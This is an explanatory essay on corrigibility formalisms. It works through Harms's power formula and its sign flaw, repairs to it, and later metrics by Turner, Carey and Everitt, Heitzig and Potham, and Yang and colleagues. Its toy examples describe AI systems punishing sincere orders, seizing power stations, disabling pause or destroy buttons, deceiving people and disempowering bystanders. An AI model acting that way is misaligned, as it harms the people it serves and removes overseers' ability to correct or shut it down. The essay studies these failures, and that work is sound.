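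An AI that sees only the order has to treat everyone who places it alike, so it again picks the outcome whose value to the person who gave the order is furthest above its average value across Q. Burning the kitchen is now useless, because all three diners hate it equally. But suppose the kitchen can also make a spiteful pizza. It is slightly worse than the usual one, so the pizza lover values it at 90. The cake lover and the broccoli lover find the way it is made so unpleasant that both value it at −100.

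| Response to "pizza, please" | Value to the pizza lover | Value to each of the others | Average of the three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pizza | 100 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Spiteful pizza | 90 | −100 | −36.7 | 126.7 |
| Burned kitchen | −100 | −100 | −100 | 0 |

The AI maximizes the difference in the last column. If a spiteful version of each dish exists, serving them all gives a power of 126.7, nearly as much as an AI could get by reading minds and burning the kitchen. The AI would also choose a spiteful pizza that the diner values at 1 over a plain one that the diner values at 100, by 67.3 to 66.7, as long as the others value the spiteful result at −100.

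The two other diners are hypothetical people the principal might have been. But many real people have values unlike the principal's, and they would have to live with the outcome. If an engineer asked this AI for paperclips, it would make them in whichever way did the most damage to things that other people value and the engineer doesn't.

Harms had already raised this worry about the baseline term in 2024. Wrecking the paperclip machines added 12.5 points to a score of 50, and the spiteful pizza adds 60 points to a score of 66.7, so the size of the problem depends on the worst outcome the AI can find that the principal will still tolerate.

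The problem Harms found in 2025 is worse because it removes the limit set by the principal's tolerance. An AI that sees only the order still gives the diner's own enjoyment some weight, so it serves the spiteful pizza rather than burning the kitchen. An AI that also sees the diner's values gives that enjoyment no weight in the matched case, so it has no preference between the spiteful pizza and the burned kitchen, which are equally bad for the other two diners.

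### How Harms found the flaw

Towards_Keeperhood's forum profile gives the name Simon Skade and describes mostly independent alignment research between February 2022 and August 2025. The toy problem that led Harms to the flaw was probably Skade's question about stopping an AI mid-task, which Harms had already answered at length with math. Another of Harms's replies to Skade has an example that uses the date 6 November 2025, so Harms may have found the flaw less than two weeks before publishing it.

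The formula had been public for 17 months by then, and in *0. CAST* Harms had named proposing a new formalism as one of three main purposes of the series. But the readers who commented mostly asked about the similarity factor, the many-day version and the difference between wants and orders. Skade came closest to the problem by asking about forced pizza orders. Harms's answer relied on the baseline term, and neither of them asked what else an AI might do to make that term small.

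Harms included the minus sign so that a power of zero would match his intuitive sense of being powerless, and it does for mind-reading servants and dictated orders. But an AI that maximizes the whole expression will look for ways to lower the subtracted part, which here is how well the world goes for a randomly chosen person. His new rule of thumb was to be extremely cautious about putting a minus sign in front of anything meant to reflect human values, even values that nobody actually holds.

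He put the lesson not to trust his mathematics ahead of this one, and was glad the 2024 posts had included a blanket warning to that effect. He suggested that pessimistic readers might take the episode as a sign that even rather obvious formal errors can go unnoticed and that people easily convince themselves something is safe. He also called it very weak evidence that sign errors could lead to s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale). But the minus sign in his formula was deliberate, so proofreading for misplaced signs would not have caught the problem. Finding it required asking what a capable AI would do to make the second half of the formula small.

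One commenter proposed turning the episode into an exercise. Harms would present the idea, the reasons it had seemed hopeful and the formula, then tell readers it was dangerously broken and ask them to find the flaw without looking at the answer. The commenter thought practice in attacking ambitious theoretical work was rare and important. Skade thought being scared of minus signs was a good lesson.

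## Attempts to repair the formula

Harms published the flaw along with two possible changes to the formula, and forum readers suggested others. Neither Harms nor the readers worked out any scores, so the calculations below are new. They use the three diners from the earlier example, each of whom values their own dish at 100, the other two dishes at 0 and a burned kitchen at −100.

A repaired formula has to rank obedience above three other policies. One is to burn the kitchen in the matched case and obey otherwise. Another is to serve spiteful versions of the dishes, which are worth 90 to the person who ordered them and −100 to everyone else. The third is to send everyone pizza whatever they order.

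### Dropping the baseline term

What Harms called the obvious patch is to delete the half of the formula that causes the trouble:

```
power(x) = E[ v(d) ]    with  v, v′ ~ Q,   a ~ P(A | x, v),   d ~ P(D | x, v′, a)
```

The repaired formula keeps the first half unchanged and subtracts nothing, so the AI does not benefit from making things worse for people who mean what they say.

| Policy | Original formula | Without the baseline term |
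|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 66.7 | 100 |
| Burns the kitchen in the matched case | 133.3 | 33.3 |
| Serves spiteful dishes | 126.7 | 90 |
| Serves everyone pizza | 0 | 33.3 |

Obedience now scores highest. The mind-reading servants still score only 33.3, because they respond to a random face and bring the scorer's favorite a third of the time.

But the gap between obeying and burning the kitchen depends on how many value functions Q contains. With n equally likely diners, each with a different favorite, the order matches the random face with probability 1/n. Burning the kitchen when they match scores 100 − 200/n, which is 33.3 for three diners, 80 for ten and 99.8 for a thousand, while obedience always scores 100.

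A perfect maximizer would still obey, however small the gap. The problem arises when a real kitchen has to trade one fault against another. Suppose one kitchen obeys everybody but loses three orders in every thousand. A lost order is worth 0 to the diner, so this kitchen scores 99.7. Another kitchen never loses an order but burns down whenever the diner sincerely wants the dish, and it scores 99.8. Real diners nearly always want what they order, so the kitchen with the higher score would burn down almost every night.

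Sincere orders carry so little weight because the formula pairs each order with a randomly chosen face. Letting the kitchen see the face of the person ordering would give these orders full weight, and burning the kitchen in the matched case would then score −100. But Harms introduced the random face to keep the mind-readers from scoring well, and without it they score 100 while ignoring every order. If diners order the wrong dish one time in ten, the mind-readers outscore the obedient servants 100 to 90.

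### Satisfaction without control

Deleting the baseline term also changes what the formula measures. Harms had subtracted it so that a powerless person would have a power of 0. Without it, the score is high whenever people get things they like, even if their orders played no part.

Suppose the kitchen can supply cake and broccoli only 10% of the time, and a diner who orders one when it is unavailable gets nothing, which is worth 0. Suppose also that the cake lover and the broccoli lover value pizza at 50. If the kitchen follows orders, the pizza lover gets 100 and the others get 10 each on average, so the score is (100 + 10 + 10) ÷ 3 = 40. If the kitchen sends everyone pizza, the score is (100 + 50 + 50) ÷ 3 = 66.7. An AI using the shortened formula would therefore ignore the orders and send everyone pizza.

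The original formula ranks these two kitchens the other way round. A kitchen that sends everyone pizza gives the same result whoever places the order, so power is 0. For a kitchen that follows orders, the baseline term is the average value of what a random diner's order brings. An order for pizza is worth 66.7 on average, and an order for cake or broccoli is worth 3.3, so the baseline term is 24.4 and power is 40 − 24.4 = 15.6.

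The AI could also leave the kitchen's habits alone and make every diner say "pizza". That scores 66.7 too, compared with 40 if they order freely. Harms's reply to Skade about forced orders no longer holds, because it relied on the baseline term. The similarity factor doesn't help either, because the AI has changed only what the diners say, not their values.

By their own values, the diners are better off with pizza on average, and an AI built to make people happy would do well to send it. But corrigibility was supposed to be different from making people happy. A cake lover who would rather wait for cake, or who has a reason for ordering it that the value function doesn't record, has no way to make the kitchen respond.

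### Vague orders

Harms's own worry about the shortened formula was that when an order doesn't make clear what the principal wants, the AI would fall back on typical or simple values. If gathering power would serve most of those values, the AI might keep gathering it until somebody resolved the ambiguity.

Suppose the principal says "make things better", which every possible principal would say, and the AI could take over the town's power stations. Value functions with 70% of the probability in Q assign 60 to the takeover, because an AI with more resources could do more to satisfy them, and the other 30% assign it −100. All of them assign 0 to leaving the stations alone. The takeover scores 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12, so the AI takes the stations. Under the original formula it has no reason to, because the order is the same for every principal. Both halves of the formula equal 12 if the AI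 takes the stations and 0 if it doesn't, so their difference is 0 either way.

With these numbers, the AI would go ahead whenever people who like the takeover held more than 62.5% of the weight among those who would give that order. What the AI knows about its actual principal makes no difference, because the formula draws the face the AI sees independently of the values that score the result. A principal who plainly loathes the idea has no more effect on the decision than one who loves it, unless the principal says so.

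The AI does have a reason to make it easy for the principal to express preferences. If it asks first, the people who like the takeover get it and the others are left alone, which scores 0.7 × 60 = 42. Harms also expected the AI to give its principal a clear way to express preferences, since it could then optimize for those in particular, but he still found the arrangement worrying. The incentive to ask is strong only while somebody can answer. If the principal is asleep or out of reach for a month, the AI must choose between taking over, which scores 12, and leaving everyone alone, which scores 0.

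### Hiding the principal's real values

The other change that Harms proposed keeps the baseline term and tries to stop the AI from telling sincere orders apart. In the original baseline term, the person who gives the order is also the person whose face the AI sees, so the two always match. Harms drew a third set of values, v* (read "v star"), and let the world respond to that instead:

```
power(x) =
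    E[ v(d) ]     with  v, v′ ~ Q,       a  ~ P(A | x, v),    d  ~ P(D | x, v′, a)
  − E[ v(d′) ]    with  v, v′, v* ~ Q,   a′ ~ P(A | x, v′),   d′ ~ P(D | x, v*, a′)
```

Now the order and the face match only by chance in both terms. An obedient kitchen still scores 100 − 33.3 = 66.7. If the AI burns the kitchen when the order and face match, the first term is still 33.3. In the baseline term, the kitchen burns a third of the time and otherwise serves a dish worth 33.3 to a random diner, for an average of −11.1. The score is 33.3 + 11.1 = 44.4, so obedience scores higher.

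Unfortunately, the spiteful dishes still score 126.7. This isn't an accident of the numbers. For each order o, let m(o) be the mix of outcomes that the AI produces in response, averaged over all the faces it might see. Let v(m) be the average value of such a mix to someone with the values v. If orders reveal values exactly, the two halves become:

```
first half      =  sum over v of          Q(v) × v( m(v) )
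baseline term   =  sum over v and v′ of   Q(v) × Q(v′) × v( m(v′) )
```

Neither line depends on the face any more, so an AI that never saw a face and chose its response to each order at random with the same probabilities would get the same score. The best score under the new formula is therefore the best that an AI seeing only the order can reach under the old one, and the AI that reaches it serves spiteful dishes.

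The same two lines show a subtler fault, which is that the formula does not distinguish random failures from failures that happen when diners order what they want. Suppose one AI burns the kitchen whenever the order matches the diner's tastes, and another ignores the diner's face and burns the kitchen at random on one evening in three. Both produce the same mix of outcomes for every order, so both score 44.4. But real diners mostly order what they want, so the first AI would ruin nearly all of their dinners and the second would ruin a third.

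This also affects the shortened formula, which keeps only the first of the two lines. Any machine sometimes fails, and under either repair, an AI that had to fail once in a thousand orders would have no reason to avoid failing exactly when its principal meant the order, provided the match was equally rare under Q.

Harms objected to the whole approach on similar grounds. He described it as an attempt to cut the causal arrow between what the principal values and what the AI does, and pointed out that nobody can cut it in the actual world, where the AI's policy has to operate. If the designers choose the policy using a model in which the AI can't see the principal's values, but the AI can see them in the actual world, they have no way of knowing what it will do. For example, the random and the selective kitchen-burner look identical in the model but behave very differently outside it.

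Harms concluded that developers would have to teach the AI to ignore its principal's values rather than just assume it can't work them out. An AI that responded only to orders couldn't single out sincere ones to punish. Combined with the shortened formula, this would make obeying a clear order the best response, but it wouldn't solve the problems with satisfaction and vague orders.

This would be a strange thing to train, though, because the similarity factor requires the AI to estimate what its principal values, so that it can avoid disturbing those values, and the AI would have to set that estimate aside whenever it received an order. Orders are also hard to separate from their context. A capable reader can infer something about whether the sender means a message from its wording, its timing and the messages before it.

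Harms also objected that this version is even more complicated, keeps the minus sign, and doesn't seem to capture the idea of power cleanly.

### Subtracting only part of the baseline

A reader who reviewed the series under *0. CAST* expected the formula to have a plausible, or at least plausible-seeming, fix and wished somebody would test it. One suggestion was to subtract only half of the baseline term. The reviewer thought this would prevent the AI from ruining the universe, but not from accumulating resources and handing them to the user.

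The review states the idea in one line of loose notation. If that line means the original formula with the baseline term halved, the repair fails. With three diners, obedience scores 100 − 16.7 = 83.3, and burning the kitchen in the matched case scores 33.3 + 50 = 83.3. The spiteful dishes score 90 + 18.3 = 108.3, higher than both.

Increasing the number of diners breaks the tie in favor of burning the kitchen. With ten diners, obedience scores 100 − 5 = 95 and burning the kitchen scores 80 + 50 = 130. Halving the baseline term restores the diner's own values to the matched case, where they had dropped out. But the values of the other nine diners count against the outcome, and together they weigh nine times as much as the diner's own.

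Nor would a smaller share solve the problem. If the formula subtracts a share c of the baseline term, the scores with n equally likely diners are:

```
obeys                                    100 − 100c/n
burns the kitchen in the matched case    100 − 200/n + 100c
```

Burning the kitchen wins whenever c is greater than 2/(n + 1). That limit is 50% for three diners, about 18% for ten and 0.2% for a thousand. Whatever share the designers choose will exceed the limit if the list of possible principals is long enough, and Harms wanted the list to cover every possible value function.

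A smaller share also weakens the formula's reason for listening. Take the kitchen that struggles with cake and broccoli, and let the AI choose between sending everyone pizza, following orders, and following them except in the matched case, when it burns the kitchen:

| Share of the baseline term subtracted | Everyone gets pizza | Obeys | Burns the kitchen in the matched case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7 | 40 | −6.7 |
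| 25% | 50 | 33.9 | 18.3 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 27.8 | 43.3 |
| 75% | 16.7 | 21.7 | 68.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 15.6 | 93.3 |

Obedience doesn't score highest in any row, or at any share in between. Sending everyone pizza scores highest up to a share of 44%, and burning the kitchen scores highest above that. Subtracting more of the baseline makes the score depend on whether orders matter, but it also increases the reward for making things bad for people who mean their orders. Here, burning the kitchen starts to outscore obedience at a share of 37.5%, while obedience doesn't beat pizza until the share reaches 63%.

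Obedience does better in some other kitchens. If cake and broccoli were easy to find, it would beat pizza at every share, and with only three diners it would beat burning the kitchen at any share under about 46%. A designer who knew all the dishes and diners in advance could look for a share that worked, but the designer of a general-purpose AI doesn't know them.

### A floor under the baseline term

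The reviewer's other suggestion limits how low the subtracted part can go. The formula would subtract whichever is larger, the baseline term or the value of the outcome when there are "no actions". The review doesn't specify whose actions these are, or whether to compare the averages or each pair of sampled values. Its most favorable reading takes them to be the AI's actions and makes a separate comparison for every pair:

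```
power = E[ v( f(v′, v) ) − max( v( f(v′, v′) ), v(idle) ) ]    with  v, v′ ~ Q
```

As before, f gives the outcome for a person's real values and the values the order expresses. The outcome "idle" is what happens if the AI does nothing. For the diners, that means no dinner, which is worth 0 to everybody.

The floor is a sensible repair, because a subtracted term is dangerous only when the AI can affect it. Empowerment also subtracts the principal's power under the null policy, but the AI cannot gain from that subtraction because its actions do not change what would have happened had it done nothing. The floor uses the same fixed reference point to stop the AI from gaining by making the baseline term negative.

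| Policy | Score with the floor |
|---|---|
| Obeys | 66.7 |
| Does nothing in the matched case and otherwise obeys | 66.7 |
| Serves spiteful dishes | 60 |
| Burns the kitchen in the matched case | 33.3 |
| Serves everyone pizza | 0 |

Of all the repairs, this one does best on the three diners. It scores obedience above spite, arson, and ignoring orders. But in the matched case, where the pizza lover asks for pizza, obeying only ties with doing nothing, because serving the pizza adds 100 to the first part of the formula and takes 100 from the second.

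If the other diners like pizza even slightly, obedience loses instead of tying. If every diner values the two dishes that aren't their favorite at 10, obedience scores 100 − 40 = 60, while an AI that does nothing in the matched case still scores 66.7. That AI would cook only for people who had ordered something they didn't want. This failure is fairly safe, since an engineer who sincerely asked for a shutdown would get one, though one who sincerely asked for paperclips would get nothing.

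The repair fails in the cases where people most need the AI to act, because the floor is set at the value of doing nothing, which can be very low. Suppose a fire has already started and will destroy the kitchen unless the AI puts it out. Doing nothing is now worth −100 to everyone, so the floor has no effect and the repaired formula gives the same scores as the original. The AI gets 133.3 for letting the kitchen burn in the matched case and 66.7 for saving it and serving dinner. A medical AI would face the same choice with a patient who is sure to die without treatment.

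Other readings of the review do worse. If the "no actions" are the principal's, the comparison is with what happens when the principal stays silent, which the AI also decides. The AI can burn the kitchen whenever a diner says nothing, which lowers the floor to −100 and brings the score for burning the kitchen in the matched case back to 133.3. If the formula compares the two averages instead of each pair, spiteful dishes score 90 and beat obedience, because the floor replaces their average baseline term of −36.7 with 0.

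The floor also works poorly with the change Harms made for long periods. To stop the AI from copying an imaginary replacement, he suggested that the null policy should freeze the AI for only the present moment. But what happens while the AI is frozen depends on what it did beforehand. An AI that gave some weight to future days could leave the gas on every night, so that the kitchen would soon burn down if the AI froze, and the floor would drop to −100 again.

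The same reviewer also suggested studying goals that resemble corrigibility but have a twist. For example, an AI might be scored on how much better its user performs a task with its advice than a weak AI model does with the same advice. Suppose plain advice lets the user reach 90 points and the weak model 70, while advice full of specialist shorthand lets the user reach 80 and the weak model only 10. The AI would score 20 for the plain advice and 70 for the shorthand, so it would give its user worse advice to keep the weak model from benefiting. The reviewer expected a pull like this, towards being clear to the user and not helping the weak, and thought it might lead the AI to bring about a different future. The reviewer's alternative was to compare the user with one who never received any advice. This avoids the problem because the AI's choice of words can't affect how that second user performs.

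### Learning what people usually want

Skade read the formula's "values" as fairly short-term goals that a principal might want fulfilled. He suggested learning the distribution of such goals from people and using it in place of Q. He thought the formula without the baseline term would then probably be fine, though he put this partly as a question.

Using a learned distribution of values deals with the vague order. Few people, asked what they want this week, would want an AI to take over the town's power stations. If 2% of the distribution favored the takeover and 98% opposed it, the takeover would score 0.02 × 60 − 0.98 × 100, or about −97, and the AI would leave the stations alone. The AI would also stop preparing for wishes that no human has, which a simplicity-weighted Q might force it to do.

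Harms fixed Q in advance so that an AI couldn't raise its score by changing which values were likely. A learned distribution loses this protection if the designers keep updating it as people's goals change, because the AI can then change the goals. In the kitchen that struggles with cake and broccoli, obeying the diners scores 40 when the three kinds are equally common. If an advertising campaign makes 90% of people pizza lovers and leaves 5% for each of the other dishes, obeying them scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91.

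The similarity factor might not prevent the campaign. It covers only the principal's values, so an AI that changed the general public's tastes but not its principal's would keep a factor of 1. Even if the campaign shifted the principal's values in the same way, from an even split to 90%, 5% and 5%, the factor would be about 0.49. The product of 91 and 0.49 is about 45, which is still more than 40.

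The designers could collect the goals once, before switching the AI on, and never update them. This removes the incentive, but the list slowly goes out of date. It also doesn't restore the control that was lost with the baseline term. A realistic list makes that loss worse, because people's wants are much more alike than the value functions in a simplicity-weighted Q. If 90% of diners want pizza and the kitchen mishears 12% of all orders, following orders scores 88 and sending everyone pizza scores 90. If pizza were one of three equally common favorites, sending everyone pizza would score only 33.3.

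Shutdown orders are unusual. Suppose 1% of the learned goals involve switching the AI off. People with those goals value a shutdown at 100 and being ignored at −100, and everyone else has ordinary tasks worth up to 100. If keeping a shutdown channel open lowers the value of the ordinary work by 3%, the AI scores 0.99 × 97 + 0.01 × 100, or about 97, with the channel, and 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98 without it, so it would remove the channel. If a third of the sampled principals wanted a shutdown, the AI would score about 98 with the channel and 33 without it, so it would keep the channel. The designers would therefore need to add weight by hand to the orders that matter most to safety, and judge how much was enough.

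Combining Skade's proposal with the original baseline term does not recover the control either, because a learned distribution makes it clearer to the AI how to ruin the world.

Harms had rejected the formula before these suggestions arrived. In the November post he described both of his own patches and adopted neither. He thought the formula should be abandoned and kept only as a cautionary tale, and his overview, *0. CAST*, now includes a note that the attempt "failed catastrophically".

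## Scores that count the goals a person could reach

Harms's formula rewards ruin because it subtracts how well the world goes for other people the principal might have been. An AI can also be judged across many possible goals without that subtraction. In 2020 the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a test he called non-obstruction, which takes each goal separately and checks whether switching the AI on makes it harder to attain:

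```
for every goal g in the set:    V(g, AI on)  ≥  V(g, AI off)
```

V(g, AI on) is how well things turn out, judged by g, for a person who pursues g while the AI is running. V(g, AI off) is the same measure without the AI. Suppose the three diners, with the same values as before, can cook cake and broccoli at home but not pizza.

| What the AI does | Pizza lover | Cake lover | Broccoli lover | Non-obstructive? |
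|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it is off) | 0 | 100 | 100 | |
| Serves everyone pizza | 100 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Cooks what each diner orders | 100 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Reads faces and ignores orders | 100 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Burns the kitchen when the order is sincere | −100 | −100 | −100 | No |

Burning the kitchen fails the test because each column describes the matched case, in which a person holds a goal and acts on it. The mind-readers pass because the test measures what people get, not whether their orders make a difference. The test has the same weakness as the floor under the baseline term. If a fire was going to destroy the kitchen anyway, an AI that lets it burn passes.

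In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) worked out what non-obstruction means for shutdown. They call a person vigilant if that person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to do better with the AI off. They proved that an AI obeys shutdown requests and keeps the person vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's values and behavior that preserves vigilance.

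This doesn't stop an AI from making itself indispensable. Suppose an AI takes over a town's electricity and lowers the residents' utility from 0 to −50, but switching it off now would lower their utility to −100. A vigilant resident has no reason to ask for a shutdown. The AI passes Carey and Everitt's version of the test, which compares the running AI with one that shuts down after it has acted. It fails Turner's test, which compares it with never switching the AI on, but an AI that leaves the residents at 10 and would leave them at −100 if it stopped would pass. Carey and Everitt therefore add a requirement called caution, which says people must be able to shut the AI down without ending up below a neutral level. They acknowledge that checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the person's true values, and a designer who knew those could build an AI to maximize them.

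### Counting reachable goals

Non-obstruction gives only a pass or a fail. Heitzig and Potham proposed a score that an AI can maximize in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), and derived a revised version largely from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Potham and Harms also wrote the 2025 paper on foundation models.

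In the 2026 version, a goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Alice has pizza. A person's capability for a goal is the chance that they will reach it, discounted for delay:

```
capability(g, s) = 1                                           if state s belongs to g
                 = 0                                           if s is final and outside g
                 = discount × E[ capability(g, next state) ]   otherwise

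individual power(s) = log2( sum over all goals g of  capability(g, s)² )
```

With a discount of 0.99, a goal that someone is certain to reach in ten steps has a capability of about 0.90. Individual power is measured in bits and is a different quantity from Harms's power. Leaving out the discount, it works like this:

| Situation | Sum of squares | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Four goals, each reachable for certain | 4 | 2 bits |
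| Four goals, each reachable 90% of the time | 3.24 | 1.7 bits |
| Two goals, each reachable for certain | 2 | 1 bit |
| Four goals, each reachable half the time | 1 | 0 bits |
| One outcome happens whatever the person does | 1 | 0 bits |
| Four outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does | 0.25 | −2 bits |

The axioms require an exponent above 1, so that reliable choices count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham chose 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. For example, with four possible outcomes, someone who fully controls the result has 2 bits, and someone whose result is purely random has −2.

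Squaring can favor an AI that acts without asking, as a case from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper illustrates. An AI can do task A or task B, and it has two buttons. If it leaves them unlabeled, the person has to guess, each goal has a capability of 0.5, and the squared capabilities sum to 0.5. If the AI does A without asking, the sum is 1. If it labels the buttons and follows the labels, a person who never presses the wrong one can get either task, and the sum is 2. The AI therefore has a reason to make promises and keep them. But if the person presses the wrong button 30% of the time, the sum for labeled buttons is 2 × 0.7² = 0.98, so doing A without asking scores higher. Harms's formula gives a positive score to any choice that works better than chance, and 0 to an AI that ignores the person.

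### Many people and many days

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use a sum in which the least powerful weigh most:

```
group power = −log2( sum over people h of  2^(−ξ × individual power of h) )
```

The number ξ (xi) sets how strongly the score favors equality, and the 2025 paper sets it to 1. Two people with 2 bits each then have a group power of −log2(¼ + ¼) = 1 bit. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the total is the same but the group power is about −0.1. If each has 1 bit, the equivalent of one yes-or-no choice, no gain for one can make up for the other losing that choice.

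The score treats time similarly. A day on which people have little power lowers the score more than a day on which they have correspondingly great power raises it, and later days count somewhat less. The 2026 paper takes a similar approach to uncertain futures. The AI picks higher-scoring actions more often, but it doesn't always pick the best one. Heitzig and Potham chose this rule because their score almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a perfect maximizer might drive those to extremes.

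The AI never estimates what anyone actually wants. Heitzig and Potham argue that people's goals change, can't be determined from their behavior, and can't be predicted with certainty. Their AI needs only a model of how the world works and a model of how a person would act if they had a given goal. It calculates the person's capability to reach each goal on its list and weights all the goals equally.

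Like Harms's fixed Q, this removes any reward for talking someone into wanting what is easy to supply, but it also removes any penalty for changing what they want. If Alice orders the wrong dish one time in ten and her servants make no mistakes, her individual power over three dishes is log2(3 × 0.81), or about 1.3 bits. A drug that ended her mistakes and replaced her tastes would raise it to about 1.6 bits, and the score has no similarity factor to penalize the change in her tastes.

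### Can the AI still gain by ruining things?

The 2026 axioms require every state to belong to at least one goal, so the diners' list of goals must include a burned kitchen. An AI that does whatever people ask makes all four goals reachable and scores 2 bits. If the AI instead burns the kitchen whenever an order is sincere, only the person who wanted a fire succeeds, and the score is 0.

The same holds in general, because the result of every step of the calculation rises when anyone's capability for any goal rises. The formula for group power contains two minus signs, which Harms had learned to be wary of, but their effects cancel. More individual power makes each term of the sum smaller, and a smaller sum makes group power larger. An AI can't score higher by lowering people's capabilities unless doing so raises somebody's capability elsewhere or later.

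The mind-reading servants, who ignore what people say, score zero under Harms's formula but can do well under Heitzig and Potham's, which always pairs a diner's behavior with that diner's own goal. If the model of behavior includes facial expressions, servants who read them perfectly score 1.6 bits, while obedient servants score 1.3 when diners misspeak one time in ten. If the model includes only spoken orders, the mind-readers have no expressions to read. So whether the score favors an AI that listens to people depends on what the modeler counts as behavior.

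The score also depends on which goals are listed. If the list distinguishes 64 wallpapers and four dinners, full control of the wallpaper is worth 6 bits and full control of dinner is worth 2, so an AI with time to arrange only one will give the person control of the wallpaper. Heitzig and Potham warn of this kind of distortion and suggest making each state a goal. The score then depends on how finely the modeler divides the world into states.

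### If the model of people is wrong

The score's safety depends mostly on the model of human behavior. Suppose an AI can offer four options labeled in a terse code or two labeled in plain words. Its model predicts that people will read the code correctly 95% of the time, so the four options score log2(4 × 0.9025), or about 1.9 bits, and the two plain ones score 1 bit. If real people can't read the code and press at random, the true score of the four options is −2 bits. The AI still offers the code, and nothing in its calculations reveals the error. Heitzig and Potham call this "wishful thinking". They warn that training might produce convenient but inaccurate models, and they ask for independent teams to attack the whole approach.

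An accurate model can also lead the AI to deceive people. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people each choose whether to cooperate. Each has a three-quarters chance of reaching their goal if both cooperate, and a one-sixth chance if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person has a one-third chance and the other is certain to succeed. Someone who expects the other to refuse therefore does better by cooperating, so an AI can get both to cooperate by falsely convincing each that the other will refuse. The group power is then about −1.8 bits, compared with −3.3 if they knew what to expect and one of them cooperated alone. Heitzig and Potham say that the better result might justify the deception, but they also suggest a penalty for any gap between what people expect of each other and what they do.

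Other results are closer to what Harms wanted. Suppose a person who wants the AI to do A or B gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each question takes one step, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. In the 2026 version, each goal has a capability of 0.891 if the AI obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the AI asks once and then obeys. The 2025 version didn't discount the first round of questions, and its AI asks twice.

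### The pause button and the destroy button

The score does worst on the shutdown problem, which corrigibility research began with. Heitzig and Potham gave their AI a pause button and a destroy button, and let it disable either. A working button gives the person more options, but a destroyed AI can no longer help them.

In one calculation from the 2025 paper, a person can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with the AI's help. At each step the AI expects a 1% chance that they will pause it and a 1% chance that they will destroy it. The AI disables the destroy button however many goals, short of 100, the person could reach alone. If the chance of destruction is only 0.1%, the AI leaves the button working, provided that the person could reach at least about 92 goals alone. It usually leaves the pause button working. But in a simulation for the 2026 paper, where the person's power is 90 without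 the AI and 100 with it, the AI also disables the pause button if it expects the person to press it more than about one time in eleven.

An AI that expects its principal to switch it off therefore has a reason to remove the switch. Harms's averaged score had a similar fault, since it led the AI to ignore a permanent shutdown order. Heitzig and Potham reply that the AI resists only when resisting increases human power, so it's unclear whether the behavior is undesirable. But the AI relies on its own estimate of how much it helps, and people want an off switch mainly for cases where that estimate is wrong.

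The AI is also protective when it could give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If that person could otherwise reach about 100 goals, then under the 2025 calculation, the AI would withhold the pill unless the chance of their taking it at any step is below roughly one in a million. Harms's corrigible AI would check that the principal understood and then hand over the pill.

### A locked door

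The 2025 paper also reports an experiment in a small grid with one robot and one simulated person. A locked door stood between the person and their real goal, a green square. The robot didn't know which cell was the goal, and its list of possible goals included every open cell. It first learned how a person would head for each cell, then learned by trial and error which of its own actions raised the score. Heitzig and Potham trained it five times from different random starting points, and each time it fetched the key, unlocked the door and stepped out of the way.

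The result shows that an AI can learn a useful sequence of steps from this score without guessing anyone's goal. The experiment doesn't test the harder cases, because opening the door helped with nearly every goal on the list and hurt with none. The robot also had no off switch to disable and nobody to deceive, and its model of the person matched the simulated person. The 2026 paper adds proofs and leaves further experiments to a companion paper.

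### People the AI doesn't serve

The grid also contained nobody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a second person, a bystander, to grids of this kind. They measured each person's influence as mutual information, which is how much information a person's actions give about the state of the world three steps later. In their definition, an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less influence than they would beside an assistant that acts at random.

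Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, with walls and movable boxes, and assigned 100 to each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each assistant in two ways, either to maximize the user's influence or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective mentioned the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

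| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's influence | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In others it built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it, or left the bystander boxed into a corner because freeing them did not help the user. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise, whereas the influence-maximizing assistants already allowed for a bystander who moves at random and so gained little by freezing the bystander.

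People in a cramped five-by-five grid get in each other's way more than they would in most places. The percentages measure how often the bystander lost influence but not how much. Still, the harm appeared without any hostile goal and depended heavily on the objective.

Harms's formula has the same gap, because it scores only the principal's power. Suppose the principal shares a meeting room with a colleague who gets her way in one dispute out of five. Half of the value functions in Q assign 50 to one use of the room and −50 to another, and the other half do the reverse. The principal's power is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30. If the AI locks the colleague out, the principal's power rises to 50 and the similarity factor stays at 1. The principal could order the AI to let her back in, but would first have to notice that she was locked out.

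As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried an objective that adds the bystander's influence to the user's. In the 106 layouts where the influence-maximizing assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective raised the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. Users reached their goals less often, and Yang and colleagues found no obvious way to decide how much weight each person should get.

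Heitzig and Potham's group power protects the weakest people less as the group grows. Suppose three people have 1 bit each. With ξ at 1, the sum is ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5, and a lower sum means more group power. If the AI takes away one person's last choice and raises the other two to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, so group power goes up. The 2026 paper proves that a larger ξ protects a person against more people, but under this rule, protecting one person's last choice from being traded for gains to 1,000 others takes a ξ of about 10.

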